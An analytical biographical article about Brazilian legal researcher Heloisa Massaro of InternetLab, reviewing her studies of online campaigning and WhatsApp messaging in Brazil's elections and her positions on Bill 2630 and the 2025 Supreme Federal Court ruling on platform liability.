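# Heloisa Massaro: legal researcher and director at InternetLab in São Paulo

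## Education and career at InternetLab

Heloisa Maria Machado Massaro is a Brazilian legal researcher who works on elections, online political speech and the regulation of internet platforms. She rose from research intern to Director for Research and Operations at InternetLab, an independent research centre in São Paulo that studies law, technology and internet policy. She is known mainly for studies of online election campaigning she co-wrote there from 2018 onwards, and for her public comments on bills and court rules meant to regulate platforms in Brazil.

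### What InternetLab does

Dennys Antonialli, Mariana Valente and Francisco Brito Cruz, all researchers linked to the University of São Paulo, founded InternetLab in 2014. They explained why in the opening letter of its yearbook for 2016 and 2017 (InternetLab, 2017). They believed that research could change policy, but the university's bureaucracy left them little room to use it to press for change. They thought legal scholarship in Brazil kept to textbooks and courtroom practice, and that few lawyers understood how the new technologies worked. The timing was also good, because Congress passed the Marco Civil, Brazil's basic internet law, that year, and more than half the population had come online a few years before. Judges and ministries were having to decide questions that hardly anyone in the country had studied.

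The founders describe research as their advocacy strategy. InternetLab gathers evidence on how a law or a company policy works in practice, then takes the results to Congress, the courts and the companies. One project compares the privacy practices of Brazilian internet providers every year, using a model from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. Another records each time Brazil has blocked an app or a website. By late 2017 the directors counted more than ten appearances at public hearings in Congress and over 200 press mentions. These figures are InternetLab's own, from a document meant to present it well, but they indicate that the small group had unusually good access.

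In its annual report for 2023, InternetLab (2025) listed five areas of work: privacy and surveillance, freedom of expression, inequalities and identities, information and politics, and culture and knowledge. Massaro made her career in information and politics. InternetLab defines that area as the effect of internet communication on democratic practice, and includes online activism, media literacy and journalism in it.

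In mid-2022, Massaro discussed InternetLab's work with Matt Stempeck, a technologist who was studying responses to disinformation for Code for All, a network of civic technology groups. In the resulting interview, *Tackling Disinformation in Brazil with InternetLab* (Stempeck, 2022), she said the centre was "occupying the role of diplomatic relationships, talking to everyone". It supplies research and brings the parties together, and she relies on other civil society organisations to do the campaigning. However, InternetLab also belongs to coalitions that campaign, including Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a Brazilian alliance of digital rights groups. This diplomatic role explains some choices that a campaigning group might not make. In 2022, for instance, InternetLab produced a guide with two marketing firms on how brands can keep their advertising money away from people who spread disinformation.

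InternetLab publishes the names of its funders. It lists the Ford Foundation and Luminate, both philanthropic funders, as its institutional supporters in 2025, WhatsApp among that year's project funders, and Google, Meta and TikTok among its former project funders. Some of the companies whose regulation InternetLab studies have therefore paid for part of its work. Massaro told Stempeck that private money was the smaller share, that she saw it as an opening for dialogue with the companies, and that InternetLab had policies to protect its independence. Stempeck does not describe those policies, so the only evidence for them here is the word of one of InternetLab's own directors.

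### The electoral court and Article 19

Two Brazilian institutions come up constantly in Massaro's work, and neither has an exact counterpart in most other countries.

The Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, or TSE) runs national elections and writes the rules for campaign advertising. It also hears disputes about both, so the same court writes the rules and decides whether a candidate's online advertisement broke them. The rules are resolutions that fill in the detail of the electoral statutes Congress passes.

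Internet campaigning was unregulated until a first resolution in 2008, according to *Direito eleitoral digital e provas digitais*, published by the regional electoral court of Mato Grosso (TRE-MT). A statute followed in 2009, then smaller reforms in 2013 and 2017, and rules on artificial intelligence in 2024. The main rulebook is a 2019 resolution, which the Superior Electoral Court has since amended. *Integridade da Informação nas Eleições e Plataformas Digitais* (2026), a study from the Brazilian law school IDP, treats the 2024 amendments as a shift to a model of preventing harm and requiring transparency from platforms. The Superior Electoral Court is an attractive audience for a researcher who wants to influence policy, because it revises its rules often and can do so without waiting for Congress.

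The court also runs a programme against electoral disinformation, which began with the 2020 elections and later became permanent. By March 2022 its partners included Google, Facebook, WhatsApp and about 70 public and private institutions, according to Brasil de Fato's *Ferramentas do TSE são insuficientes para coibir máquina da desinformação, diz especialista* (2022). InternetLab takes part in the programme. Stempeck reports that the court adopted some of InternetLab's suggestions when it updated its resolutions and has cited the centre's work in its decisions, but does not say who drafted the suggestions.

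Article 19 of the Marco Civil governs when platforms are liable for what users post. Suppose a user posts a defamatory claim about a shopkeeper, and the shopkeeper complains to the platform. The platform may take the post down, but it owes no damages if it leaves the post up. The shopkeeper has to go to court, and the platform becomes liable only if a judge orders it to remove that particular post and it fails to do so in the time allowed. Congress wanted to keep companies from deleting anything that draws a complaint just to be safe. It made an exception for intimate images shared without consent, where a notice from the person shown is enough.

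Brazilians have argued about the article for years, with critics objecting that courts are slow and posts spread quickly. In June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court, the country's constitutional court, held the article partly unconstitutional. A platform can now become liable for many kinds of unlawful post once somebody notifies it. Defamation stayed under the old rule, so the shopkeeper would still need a judge's order to make the platform liable.

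### Studies in São Paulo and Paris

Massaro earned a law degree from the University of São Paulo in 2018 and later a master's in sociology of law there, according to the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a research body she belongs to. The other dates come from a short biography in *Episode 17*, a recorded discussion with her about disinformation in Brazil and Pakistan, held by the Pakistani digital rights group Bolo Bhi.

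She was a member of the law faculty's human rights clinic in 2014 and 2015. Law clinics generally have students work on practical legal problems under supervision. In 2015 and 2016 she belonged to the university's legal anthropology group, which is part of the faculty of philosophy, languages and human sciences, not the law faculty. Legal anthropologists study how people use and experience the law, often through fieldwork, an approach very different from the textbook tradition that InternetLab's founders complained about. Clarice Tavares, one of InternetLab's heads of research, also belonged to the group, according to a conference biography from the OECD (2024).

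In 2016 and 2017, during her law degree in São Paulo, Massaro was an exchange student at the Paris School of International Affairs, part of Sciences Po. Neither biography lists a French qualification.

The two biographies differ slightly on the field of Massaro's master's degree. Bolo Bhi, which spoke to her while she was still working towards it, gave the field as jurisprudence and philosophy of law, while IPIE lists sociology of law. These may well describe the same course of study, since the university teaches both subjects in the same department. IPIE does not give the year of the degree or the title of the dissertation.

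### From intern to director

InternetLab's 2017 yearbook lists Massaro as a research intern on a team of thirteen, three of them directors. The yearbook covers two years, which include her exchange in Paris, so she probably worked at InternetLab for only part of that time. Four of her colleagues were heads of research for particular areas. Information and politics was already one of the centre's themes, but nobody was listed as its head.

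In 2018, the year she graduated, she co-wrote InternetLab's reports on that year's election campaigns. Her next known post was head of research, though publications gave the title differently. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, called her "Head of Research at InternetLab" when its Digital Forensic Research Lab interviewed her for a video series. Bolo Bhi called her head of research on information and politics, and Brasil de Fato, in Portuguese, called her *coordenadora* of the same area. All three titles almost certainly refer to one job, because InternetLab's bilingual yearbook translates *coordenadora* as "Head of Research" throughout and uses the title for a single area each time. She therefore led one area of research, a narrower post than the Atlantic Council's wording suggests.

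It is less clear when she took up that post. The Atlantic Council's interview is undated, but she discussed Brazil's COVID-19 outbreak and the hurried drafting of a "fake news" bill, so it probably dates from 2020. If so, she went from intern to head of an area in about three years, which is quick but not astonishing in an organisation of InternetLab's size.

Massaro became a director between March and November 2022, unless Brasil de Fato was using an old title when it quoted her as head of the information and politics area on 5 March. Stempeck introduced her as a director in an article published on 10 November. Stempeck wrote only "Director", while IPIE gives her full title as Director for Research and Operations. She may have had the longer title from the start or taken on operations later.

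As head of an area, Massaro was responsible for studies on one subject. By 2022 she was speaking to Stempeck for the whole organisation, about its funding and partners as well as its findings. When she describes InternetLab's research as a director, she is often describing work that colleagues did, so a finding she is quoted on may not be her own.

Outside InternetLab, Massaro belongs to the Law and Policy Strategy Group of the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a body of researchers that assesses evidence on threats to the world's information, such as disinformation and algorithmic manipulation. The panel launched in 2023, so she joined after becoming a director. Her IPIE profile doesn't include when she joined or what she has done for the group.

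It is unclear whether Massaro is still a director of InternetLab, as the centre's senior staff has changed. The Skoll Foundation, a former funder, lists Fernanda Campagnucci as executive director, and the website for the book *A internet não precisa ser assim* still did so in September 2026 (Campagnucci and Soares, 2026). Campagnucci ran Open Knowledge Brazil, a transparency organisation, until 2024. Murilo Machado, its operations director until 2025, is now InternetLab's operations manager, according to InternetLab's staff profiles. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, lists Camila Akemi Tsuzuki as InternetLab's head of research.

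These people's titles together seem to cover everything in Massaro's, but that is only weak evidence that she has left. InternetLab already had an executive director alongside other directors in 2017, when Antonialli held that title and Valente and Brito Cruz were directors. It can also have several heads of research at once, since the OECD describes Tavares as one of them, and Massaro no longer held that title by late 2022. Machado's post overlaps most with hers, but an operations manager could just as well report to a director for operations. The latest dated source that calls her a director is Stempeck's article of 10 November 2022. IPIE's undated profile, which lists her as Director for Research and Operations, must be later, since the panel launched in 2023.

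## Studies of election campaigning on social media and WhatsApp

In 2017 Brazil's Congress allowed candidates to advertise online through paid boosting, in which a campaign pays a platform to show a post to more people, but all other paid online campaign advertising remained illegal. The first national elections under this rule were in October 2018, when Jair Bolsonaro, the right-wing candidate of the PSL party, won the presidency. Journalists and researchers argued over how much the internet had helped him and his allies. Massaro co-wrote two studies relevant to this question, one about paid campaign advertising and one about the messages voters received on their phones.

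### Paid boosting by elected deputies

The advertising study came out of Você na Mira (roughly "You in the Crosshairs"), a project InternetLab ran with the British group WhoTargets.Me. Facebook users installed a browser extension that recorded the political ads they saw and Facebook's explanation for showing each one. The project's third report, *A campanha política nas redes* (Kira, Massaro and Brito Cruz, 2018), examined the 513 people who had just won seats in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress.

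The authors took each winner's declared spending from the Superior Electoral Court's website between 8 and 18 October 2018. They combined these figures with the winners' votes, their Facebook follower counts, and 35 of their ads that the extension had recorded. Because Brazil's states differ greatly in population, they divided each deputy's votes by the average for all the winners in the same state, so that deputies from large states would not look more popular than they were.

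Paid boosting was a small expense. Only 256 of the 513 winners declared any, and together they spent R$4.6 million on it, about 1.3% of the R$348.6 million that all the winners' campaigns cost. Boosting took up less than 5% of the budget for 174 of the 256, and more than 20% for only ten. Newcomers with small budgets, such as Major Vitor Hugo of the PSL (65%) and Gilson Marques of the Novo party (55%), spent the highest shares.

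Established parties such as the Workers' Party (PT) spent more on boosting than the PSL, partly because they received more public campaign money. Yet the PT and the PSL won the most seats. Bolsonaro did not boost any posts during the official campaign, according to the report. InternetLab's *Online campaigning and the boosting of posts by candidates*, an English summary of the report, attributes his side's success to a campaign that was probably "more diffuse and complex", in which unpaid supporters played a large part.

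This is good evidence that the PSL did not win its seats through Facebook ads, but much weaker evidence on whether boosting wins votes, because the study covered only winners. It could not show whether losing candidates boosted even less, or boosted just as much and lost anyway. The study also found that the PSL's deputies had about 8 million Facebook followers between them and won about 8 million votes, while the PT's had about 6 million of each. I would not read much into the match, since one person can follow many deputies but vote for only one.

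### Inconsistent accounts

The figures depend on what campaigns chose to call boosting, and Kira and colleagues found that campaigns used the term differently. Baleia Rossi, a deputy from São Paulo, declared R$47,022 as boosting for targeted emails, WhatsApp marketing and bulk messages. Kira and colleagues thought such services might well be legal, but did not count them as boosting. Other winning candidates used the category for payments to NIC.br, which registers Brazilian web addresses, and to an air taxi company.

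The browser extension and Facebook's ad library both had paid ads by Paula Belmonte, a deputy from the Federal District, but her accounts showed no spending on boosting when the researchers checked. They did not accuse her of hiding it, since candidates still had time to complete their accounts and she may have listed the spending under another heading.

Facebook and the two companies that process its payments received over R$4 million of the R$4.6 million, and Google was second with R$161,000, so stray items like the air taxi cannot have inflated the total by much. But nobody knows how much spending on boosting the campaigns left out or declared elsewhere.

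The 35 recorded ads are too few to show how campaigns in general chose their audiences. In one of them, Carla Zambelli, a PSL candidate in São Paulo, paid to promote Bolsonaro to adults anywhere in Brazil who were interested in João Amoêdo, one of his rivals for the presidency. The authors called this "cross-boosting". Bolsonaro benefited from an ad his campaign had not bought, and anyone studying only his accounts would have missed it.

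### Asking voters for their WhatsApp messages

On 18 October 2018, ten days before the presidential runoff, the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that companies had paid for mass WhatsApp messages against the PT. If true, the payments would have been undeclared and illegal donations to Bolsonaro's campaign, since Brazilian companies may not fund candidates. The story raised the question of whether other candidates had done the same.

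Campaign messages on WhatsApp were hard to study because the app uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipients can read them. There is no public archive to search, and the company cannot hand over the text. Other researchers joined public groups, which anyone with a link can enter, but this left out messages sent directly to people's phones, so InternetLab asked the recipients about the messages they got.

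In October 2018, InternetLab shared an online form on Facebook and Twitter asking voters whether they had received political messages from unknown numbers. Voters could upload screenshots and files, and give the sender's number, the approximate date and where they lived. *'Leaflets', memes, and chain messages*, the resulting 2019 study by Brito Cruz, Massaro and Borges, analysed the 78 responses. About 65% came from the southeast, Brazil's most populous region, and 11 concerned SMS rather than WhatsApp. Six people gave only the sender's details, not the message.

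Many of the messages were ordinary campaign leaflets in digital form, with a candidate's face, number and slogan. These mostly promoted candidates for Congress and the state assemblies, who needed voters to learn their names. Messages about the presidential race were more argumentative and often attacked an opponent. One chain message falsely claimed that electronic voting machines did not allow null votes and demanded that the Superior Electoral Court explain the null votes in the first-round results.

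Some of the material appeared to come from a bulk sender. On 12 and 13 September, respondents received the same video attacking Paulo Skaf, a candidate for governor of São Paulo, from numbers with the US prefix. Companies that sold mass messaging used foreign numbers to hide their identity, according to a BBC report cited in the study.

Five people in São Paulo reported that strangers had added them to groups supporting Fernando Haddad, the PT's presidential candidate. The authors suspected that this might have been sabotage but left the question open. The invitations came after Folha's story, so an opponent could have sent them to make the PT look guilty of the same thing. The groups' organisers also claimed to have found people's numbers through the electoral court's lists of party members, but the public lists contain no phone numbers.

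### Comparing the messages with campaign accounts

The messages mentioned 31 politicians and 11 parties. One of the 31 was not actually running. Most had fought elections before, which surprised the authors, who had expected to find mainly newcomers like those around Bolsonaro. They then looked up each candidate's accounts to see who had declared spending on messages. Only six had:

| Candidate | Office sought | How the voter received the message | Declared spending on messages |
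|---|---|---|---|
| Henrique Meirelles | President | WhatsApp | R$2 million on SMS |
| Romeu Zema | Governor, Minas Gerais | SMS | R$200,000 on SMS |
| Arnaldo Faria de Sá | Federal deputy, São Paulo | SMS | R$69,000 on SMS and WhatsApp |
| Antonio Anastasia | Governor, Minas Gerais | WhatsApp | R$25,000 on "electronic messages" |
| Osvaldo Mafra | Federal deputy, Santa Catarina | WhatsApp | R$6,000 on SMS |
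| Professor Calasans Camargo | Federal deputy, São Paulo | SMS | R$1,200 on SMS |

Faria de Sá was the only one to name WhatsApp, but the message about him that reached the researchers was an SMS, so they had no WhatsApp message that matched a declared WhatsApp expense. The data also contain some errors. For example, the study's full list of responses records Anastasia's messages as SMS, and it differs from the table of candidates on a few others.

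The comparison was inconclusive in Meirelles's case. On 7 September 2018, someone in Nova Iguaçu, near Rio de Janeiro, received a chain message and video about him on WhatsApp from a number with an area code from Piauí, a state in the northeast. Meirelles had declared R$2 million in spending on SMS from a company called Deep Marketing, but none on WhatsApp. The company may also have sent WhatsApp messages that the campaign reported as SMS, or a supporter in Piauí may have sent the video without telling anyone. Folha reported in November 2018, in an article the paper cites, that Meirelles's campaign had sent WhatsApp messages to people receiving Bolsa Família, a benefit for poor families. This makes the campaign a plausible source, but does not show who sent this particular message.

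Brito Cruz and colleagues had similar doubts about all the undeclared WhatsApp messages. A campaign could have paid for them under a vague heading, as the deputies in the 2018 study had done with other digital services. It could also have left them out on purpose, because declaring them might have meant admitting to something illegal. Or supporters might have sent them on their own initiative, without the candidate knowing.

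### The propaganda network hypothesis

The paper's preferred explanation for this was the propaganda network hypothesis, that election content spreads through official campaigns, supporters and activists, with no one centre in control. For example, a campaign might post a video, which a volunteer sends to a family group with a joke added. A cousin forwards it to a church group, and a businessman pays a company to send it to thousands of strangers. All of them are helping the candidate, but only the campaign has to file accounts, and it may not know about the businessman.

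Before Massaro, Brito Cruz and Mariana Valente, both directors of InternetLab, had used the idea to describe Bolsonaro's campaign in an October 2018 article for El País. The Você na Mira report drew on that article, and the WhatsApp study extended the idea to campaigns in general.

The paper described two extreme readings of the 2018 campaign. In one, supporters spread the messages spontaneously and the campaigns had no control over them. In the other, a campaign ran a coordinated operation to spread falsehoods and made it look spontaneous. The paper argued that the truth could lie at either extreme or anywhere between, and warned against both romanticising online activism and explaining everything by a conspiracy. It said that judging a given case would require knowing who had sent the messages and how they were connected to the campaign.

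This caution is sensible, but it makes the hypothesis very hard to test. Almost any set of messages would fit a network that may include central control, loose alliances and people who merely want the same result. The main evidence for the hypothesis is the variety of the 78 responses. Yet an open form would probably attract varied responses even if a few paid operations had sent most of the political spam in Brazil, because each one might account for only a handful of them. I think the hypothesis is more useful as a warning to investigators that a candidate's accounts cover only part of what is done on the candidate's behalf.

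The authors admit the study's main limits. Respondents were self-selected and do not represent Brazilian voters, so the results cannot show how common political spam was. Respondents also judged for themselves whether a message was spam, based on whether it was political and came from an unknown number. One of the 78 responses turned out to be about a message sent to the wrong person. The form also gave the authors no way to trace a message to a campaign.

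### Was mass messaging legal?

About a fifth of the study is legal analysis, the part closest to Massaro's training. It also helps explain the missing declarations, because the law on mass messaging was unclear enough to give campaigns a reason not to declare using it.

The 2017 rule on boosting, Article 57-C of Brazil's Elections Law, also requires the platform itself to sell the service. WhatsApp did not sell mass messaging in 2018, but outside companies did, using the app without WhatsApp's permission. SMS has a similar problem because the phone companies that carry it are not internet platforms under the law. The authors also argued that a boosted post appears in a space that users may or may not visit, while a message goes to a particular person's address whether they want it or not. They concluded that mass messaging was probably not boosting.

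All other paid advertising online is illegal, but Article 57-B separately allows campaigns to use messaging apps and to send electronic messages to addresses they have collected free of charge. These activities inevitably cost money, if only for staff. The authors reconciled this with the ban by reading "paid advertising" as buying space in the media, so a campaign could pay the ordinary costs of messaging its own contacts. This is a reasonable reading, although the authors accepted that the law was vague and that others could argue for a broader definition of boosting. Even a broader definition would not necessarily help a bulk sender, because Article 57-B also prohibits using outside digital tools to change the reach of campaign material.

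Whether a campaign could lawfully message people therefore depended largely on where it got their phone numbers. The law prohibits the sale of contact lists and bars certain organisations from giving candidates their customers' details. The paper said this second rule probably covered private companies after the Supreme Federal Court banned corporate donations, but called it a grey area. It considered the safest option to be a list the campaign had built itself, from people who had agreed to receive messages and could unsubscribe. Several respondents were surprised to hear from a campaign, which suggests that some senders did not meet this standard.

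WhatsApp's own terms were stricter, prohibiting bulk and automated messages even where electoral law allowed them. Since the company could not read messages, it looked for suspicious behaviour, such as an account sending many messages in a short time, and relied on user complaints. WhatsApp said it banned about two million accounts a month between November 2018 and February 2019. That figure covers abuse of every kind worldwide, so it does not indicate how much political spam the company stopped in Brazil.

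According to TRE-MT, a campaign now has 48 hours to remove someone who asks to leave its list, and risks a fine of R$100 for each message it sends after that. Messages that individuals send spontaneously, in private or in groups, are exempt. It makes sense not to regulate a voter who forwards a video to her family, but a court must first determine whether a message was spontaneous, which the 2019 study could not do.

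### Larger surveys

The 78 responses could only illustrate how people use messaging apps for politics. InternetLab later tried to measure this through regular surveys with Rede Conhecimento Social, another Brazilian organisation. The first, *The Drivers of Political Communication on Messaging Apps*, surveyed 3,113 WhatsApp users aged 16 or over in December 2020, just after that year's municipal elections. It also included seven online discussion groups. Massaro is one of its eight named authors.

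About 21% of those who answered the question had received election content from an unknown number, and 24% said a stranger had added them to a group about the elections. Political spam was evidently common, and not limited to the cases in the 2019 study. But most political content reached people through those they knew. Respondents said political news appeared most in their family and friend groups.

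InternetLab took this as evidence of overlapping networks. It found signs of abuse, but concluded that abuse did not seem capable of spreading political content widely "in a sustained and exclusive manner". This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data, because people can report that a message came from their aunt but usually cannot know whether a paid operation sent it to her first. The conclusion also suited WhatsApp, which funded the research with a donation. The report includes a statement that the company did not interfere in the design, analysis or results.

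Spam from unknown numbers seems to have become less common by the 2022 national elections. In the third edition of InternetLab's survey, *Os vetores da comunicação política em aplicativos de mensagens*, 12% of WhatsApp users had received election content from an unknown number, compared with 21% in 2020. Part of the fall may come from a change in the survey. The 2020 figure covers only the 2,650 people who answered the question, while respondents in 2022 could say they had received nothing. If everyone who skipped the question in 2020 had received nothing from unknown numbers, that year's figure would be about 18%. That would still leave a clear fall, although the two surveys covered different kinds of election.

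The share of people whom strangers added to groups did not fall similarly. In the fourth edition, InternetLab's *Os vetores da comunicação política em aplicativos de mensagens* (2024), 30% of WhatsApp users said they had left an election group after a stranger added them, compared with 33% in 2022 and 29% in 2021. The 2020 figure of 24% is not directly comparable because that survey did not ask separately about people who left and people who stayed. The tactic that puzzled the researchers in 2018 was evidently still in use.

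All four surveys also asked whether people had received candidates' campaign material:

| Survey dates | People surveyed | Received candidates' campaign material |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020, after municipal elections | 3,113 | 44% |
| December 2021, no election | 2,018 | 17% |
| December 2022, after national elections | 3,121 | 29% |
| January–February 2024, before municipal elections | 3,183 | 13% |

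The best comparison is between the two election years, when the share fell from 44% to 29%. The figure for early 2024 is low mostly because the municipal elections were still months away. Messaging apps seem to have still mattered to voters despite the fall. In both 2020 and 2022, about 36% of respondents said that content they received on WhatsApp had been at least partly important to their choice of candidate, though people are not always good judges of what influenced them.

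Massaro is the first of eight authors named in the fourth edition, which shows she was still doing research for InternetLab in 2024.

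## Public positions on Brazil's platform rules

The studies of the 2018 elections had exposed gaps in the rules on paid boosting and mass messaging. In September 2019, Massaro and three colleagues proposed ways to close them in *Internet e eleições no Brasil* (Brito Cruz, Massaro et al., 2019), which made 19 recommendations to Congress, the courts, the government, the platforms and civil society. Francisco Brito Cruz coordinated the report and wrote it with Massaro, Thiago Oliva and Ester Borges. Massaro put her name to all the recommendations, but nothing shows which ones she proposed.

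### The 2019 recommendations

Massaro and her co-authors argued mainly that Brazil still regulated campaigns as if they took place on television, with judges ordering illegal material off the air and penalising whoever made it. In their view, this works when an advertisement is easy to recognise and obviously comes from the candidate, but material in a propaganda network may come from anyone. They also thought that stronger powers to remove content would make things worse, because candidates use lawsuits over posts as part of their campaigns and each new power would give them another way to perform for voters.

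They therefore advised Congress against creating broad new speech offences and against revising the Marco Civil's rules on when platforms are liable. They wanted the authorities to pursue deceptive behaviour, such as using bots and fake accounts to make a candidate look popular. They said electoral law already prohibited much of this, but the authorities were not using those provisions. They suggested that electoral prosecutors set up specialist units to investigate it.

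The main weakness of this approach is that many people spread falsehoods sincerely. Someone who believed the chain message about null votes and forwarded it to relatives would break no rule about bots. The authors preferred to leave most such claims to journalism and public debate. The exception was discriminatory speech, for which they asked electoral judges to apply the existing law on racism, which the Supreme Federal Court had extended to homophobia and transphobia.

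The more practical proposals dealt with money, data and advertising:

- Campaigns should have fewer legal grounds for using voters' personal data than other organisations, and nobody should give or sell them a contact list without the explicit consent of the people on it.
- Candidates should declare which databases they used, how they got them, and which audiences they paid to reach.
- The Superior Electoral Court should define boosting more precisely and set rules for hiring influencers.
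- The court should let voters report political spam and upload the messages they received, much as InternetLab's own form had done in 2018.
- Platforms should publish more about who pays for political ads and whom they target, and explain how they moderate politically sensitive posts.
- The government should leave the writing of campaign rules to others, because its leaders have a stake in the next election.

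The paper also proposed letting candidates boost criticism of their opponents. The law allows boosting only to promote or benefit a candidate or party, which the paper described as restricting voters' access to negative information. The proposal kept limits on defamatory ads and ads that confuse one candidate with another. A defender of the restriction could reply that it stops rich campaigns from buying a bigger audience for their attacks. But the attacks in the WhatsApp study were circulating anyway, without the label and declared cost of a boosted post, so it is doubtful how much the restriction protects anyone.

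For the longer term, the authors suggested debating whether to hold official campaigns responsible for some of their supporters' actions, even without evidence of coordination. This would give candidates a reason to restrain their allies, but it would also expose candidates to sabotage, which the WhatsApp study had not ruled out in the case of the pro-Haddad groups.

The report's influence on electoral rules is hard to determine, since the suggestions the court took from InternetLab may have come from other work. The Marco Civil was left alone, as the report advised, until the Supreme Federal Court's ruling in 2025.

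### Bill 2630

Nine months after the report came out, the Senate passed a bill that included some of the measures the report had recommended and some it had warned against. Senator Alessandro Vieira's original text, *Projeto de Lei N° 2630, de 2020* (Vieira, 2020), proposed transparency rules for social networks and messaging services to discourage people from abusing or manipulating them.

The Senate's version of the bill of 30 June 2020 applied to services with more than two million users, according to the law firm BMA's summary, *Brazil’s Senate approves Bill on fake news* (2020). Social networks and messaging apps would have to ban inauthentic accounts and unlabelled bots, and label advertising and boosted posts. They would also need an office in Brazil with access to their databases, to comply with Brazilian court orders. Social networks would have to report every quarter on the automated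 accounts they found and the measures they took.

Messaging apps would also have to limit how many times users could share the same message and check that people had agreed to join a group. The second rule was aimed at strangers adding voters to election groups, a practice recorded in Massaro's WhatsApp study.

The most controversial duty was to keep logs of mass-forwarded messages. These logs might have let an investigator trace a chain message back towards its source, which was not possible in the WhatsApp study. But the apps would also have kept records on large numbers of people who had only forwarded harmless messages, such as jokes. Critics objected to this as surveillance, BMA reported, and said that the Senate had not consulted enough. They also pointed out that the bill did nothing to trace who was paying for disinformation, which they considered one of the best ways to fight it.

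Massaro discussed the bill with the researcher Luiza Bandeira in the Atlantic Council's video *#DFRLabCoffeeBreak with InternetLab Head of Research Heloisa Massaro*. They also talked about COVID-19 misinformation and its effect on Brazil. The think tank's summary of the video calls the bill "hastily put together" but does not attribute those words to Massaro or quote her.

The 2019 report is a better guide to her likely view. In it, Brito Cruz and colleagues urged Congress to take particular care over bills that respond to public alarm, and over those that make internet companies store content or adopt mass surveillance technology. They also asked messaging companies to fight bulk messaging without weakening end-to-end encryption. The forwarding logs are hard to reconcile with that advice, but the rules on bots and advertising were close to what the report recommended.

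The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where the speaker, Arthur Lira, set up a working group in June 2021 to study it, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Relatório do Grupo de Trabalho Aperfeiçoamento da Legislação Brasileira*. By April 2023, when deputies were about to vote on fast-tracking the bill, supporters were presenting it as a general law on platforms. In *PL das Fake News na regulação da internet*, Coutinho and Kira (2023) called it an important step in regulating the internet. They argued that the large platforms held significant power and that other countries were passing similar laws. Beatriz Kira had co-written the 2018 study of boosting with Massaro.

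The Chamber's version would have given platforms a "duty of care", requiring them to act against certain kinds of illegal content without waiting for a complaint. This content included terrorism, racism, violence against women, crimes against children and attacks on democracy. Latinoamérica21's *Regulation of Digital Platforms in Brazil*, an opinion piece by a supporter, emphasises that the bill also protected users. Platforms would have had to tell people when they removed or restricted their posts, and allow appeals. They would also have had to open their data to researchers and submit to external audits.

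Opponents said the bill would lead to censorship. Supporters fairly replied that platforms already removed posts by mistake or without explanation, and that the bill would give users a way to challenge those removals. But a duty of care also gives companies a reason to remove more posts, and an appeal helps only the users who file one.

Lira shelved the bill in June 2024, saying talk of censorship had "contaminated" it, and promised a new working group. Nearly a year later the group had not met, according to Latinoamérica21. Renata Mielli, coordinator of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, complained that Lira was restarting a debate that had already taken four years and hundreds of expert contributions, Congresso em Foco reported. Two deputies proposed a shorter replacement, Bill 4691/2024, which kept the duty to assess systemic risks but dropped the duty of care.

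### A debate on AI in campaigns

In April 2024 a Heloísa Massaro took part in a debate on artificial intelligence and election advertising, according to the contents page of Revista do ILP, a journal on the São Paulo state legislature's website. The page gives no affiliation, but given the subject, this was very likely InternetLab's Massaro. The Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral)'s *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024) had just amended the court's campaign rules to cover AI. The contents page lists only speakers and topics, so it doesn't show what she thought of the new rules.

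### The ruling on Article 19

Massaro's clearest public position is on the Supreme Federal Court's ruling of June 2025. She and Danyelle Reis, a researcher at InternetLab, assessed the ruling in *From Shield to Scrutiny* (2025) for the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that includes technology companies and human rights groups.

In the leading case, a woman in São Paulo found a fake Facebook profile that impersonated her and insulted her friends. She reported it, but Facebook left it up until a judge ordered its removal. She then sought damages, which Article 19 ruled out because Facebook had obeyed the order. An appeals court sided with her, and Facebook appealed to the Supreme Federal Court, where the case was pending for almost a decade.

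The court replaced the single rule with several, which Massaro and Reis set out:

| Content or service | When the platform becomes liable |
|---|---|
| Most crimes and unlawful acts | It leaves the content up after a notification |
| Defamation and other crimes against honour | It disobeys a judge's order |
| Email, private messaging and closed video meetings | It disobeys a judge's order |
| Copies of content that a court has already found unlawful | It leaves them up after a notification, even in honour cases |
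| Paid ads, boosted posts and bot networks | Immediately, unless it proves that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time |
| Serious crimes, such as terrorism or child sexual abuse, spread on a large scale | It has systematically failed to take adequate measures |

Massaro's early research covered private WhatsApp messages, which stay under the old rule in this scheme, and boosted posts, which now fall under one of the strictest rules.

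Massaro and Reis criticised the new general rule because it pressures platforms to remove anything that might lose them a lawsuit. Brazil has thousands of judges, who can reach different conclusions about similar posts, and the term "unlawful acts" covers a very wide range of disputes. Massaro and Reis accepted that quick removal may be justified for severe content. But they feared that platforms would also remove legitimate posts about drug policy or reproductive rights, and that people who already struggle to be heard would suffer most.

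They found other parts of the ruling too vague. The rule on identical content has no clear exception for journalism or humour, so a newspaper that reproduces a defamatory post to report on it might have to take the article down. The court said a single post cannot amount to a systemic failure, but it did not say what would, so one judge might accept ten posts as proof and another might want hundreds. It also did not explain who can sue over such a failure, or whether one person could collect damages for something that affected millions. The same principles apply to Facebook and to a small forum or volunteer-run encyclopedia, which may not be able to afford to comply.

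Even so, Massaro and Reis considered the ruling a middle ground. Justice Dias Toffoli had proposed striking down all of Article 19 and making platforms strictly liable for many kinds of content, which they thought would have been "devastating for freedom of speech". They particularly welcomed the decision to keep the old rule for defamation. People who want to intimidate journalists often sue them for defamation, and a Brazilian project that monitors such cases found that most of the lawsuits it classed as harassment relied on honour claims.

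Eight of the eleven justices thought that waiting for a court order had become inadequate against disinformation and crime online, according to Chambers' *Brazilian Supreme Court modifies the internet civil framework and expands platform liability*. The Facebook case illustrates their point well, because the woman had to go to court to remove an obvious fake and the company owed her nothing for the time it had ignored her. Massaro and Reis do not really explain what should happen to someone in her position. Their warning about excessive removal is plausible, but it was a prediction made four months after the ruling, without data on how platforms had responded.

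In 2019 Massaro and her co-authors treated a revision of the Marco Civil's liability rules as a threat to political speech. In 2025 she and Reis wrote that the law's Article 19 had struck an admired balance but had become "insufficient to address the complexity of today's online ecosystem". She still objected to making platforms liable post by post, but she now wanted a broader law with proper oversight.

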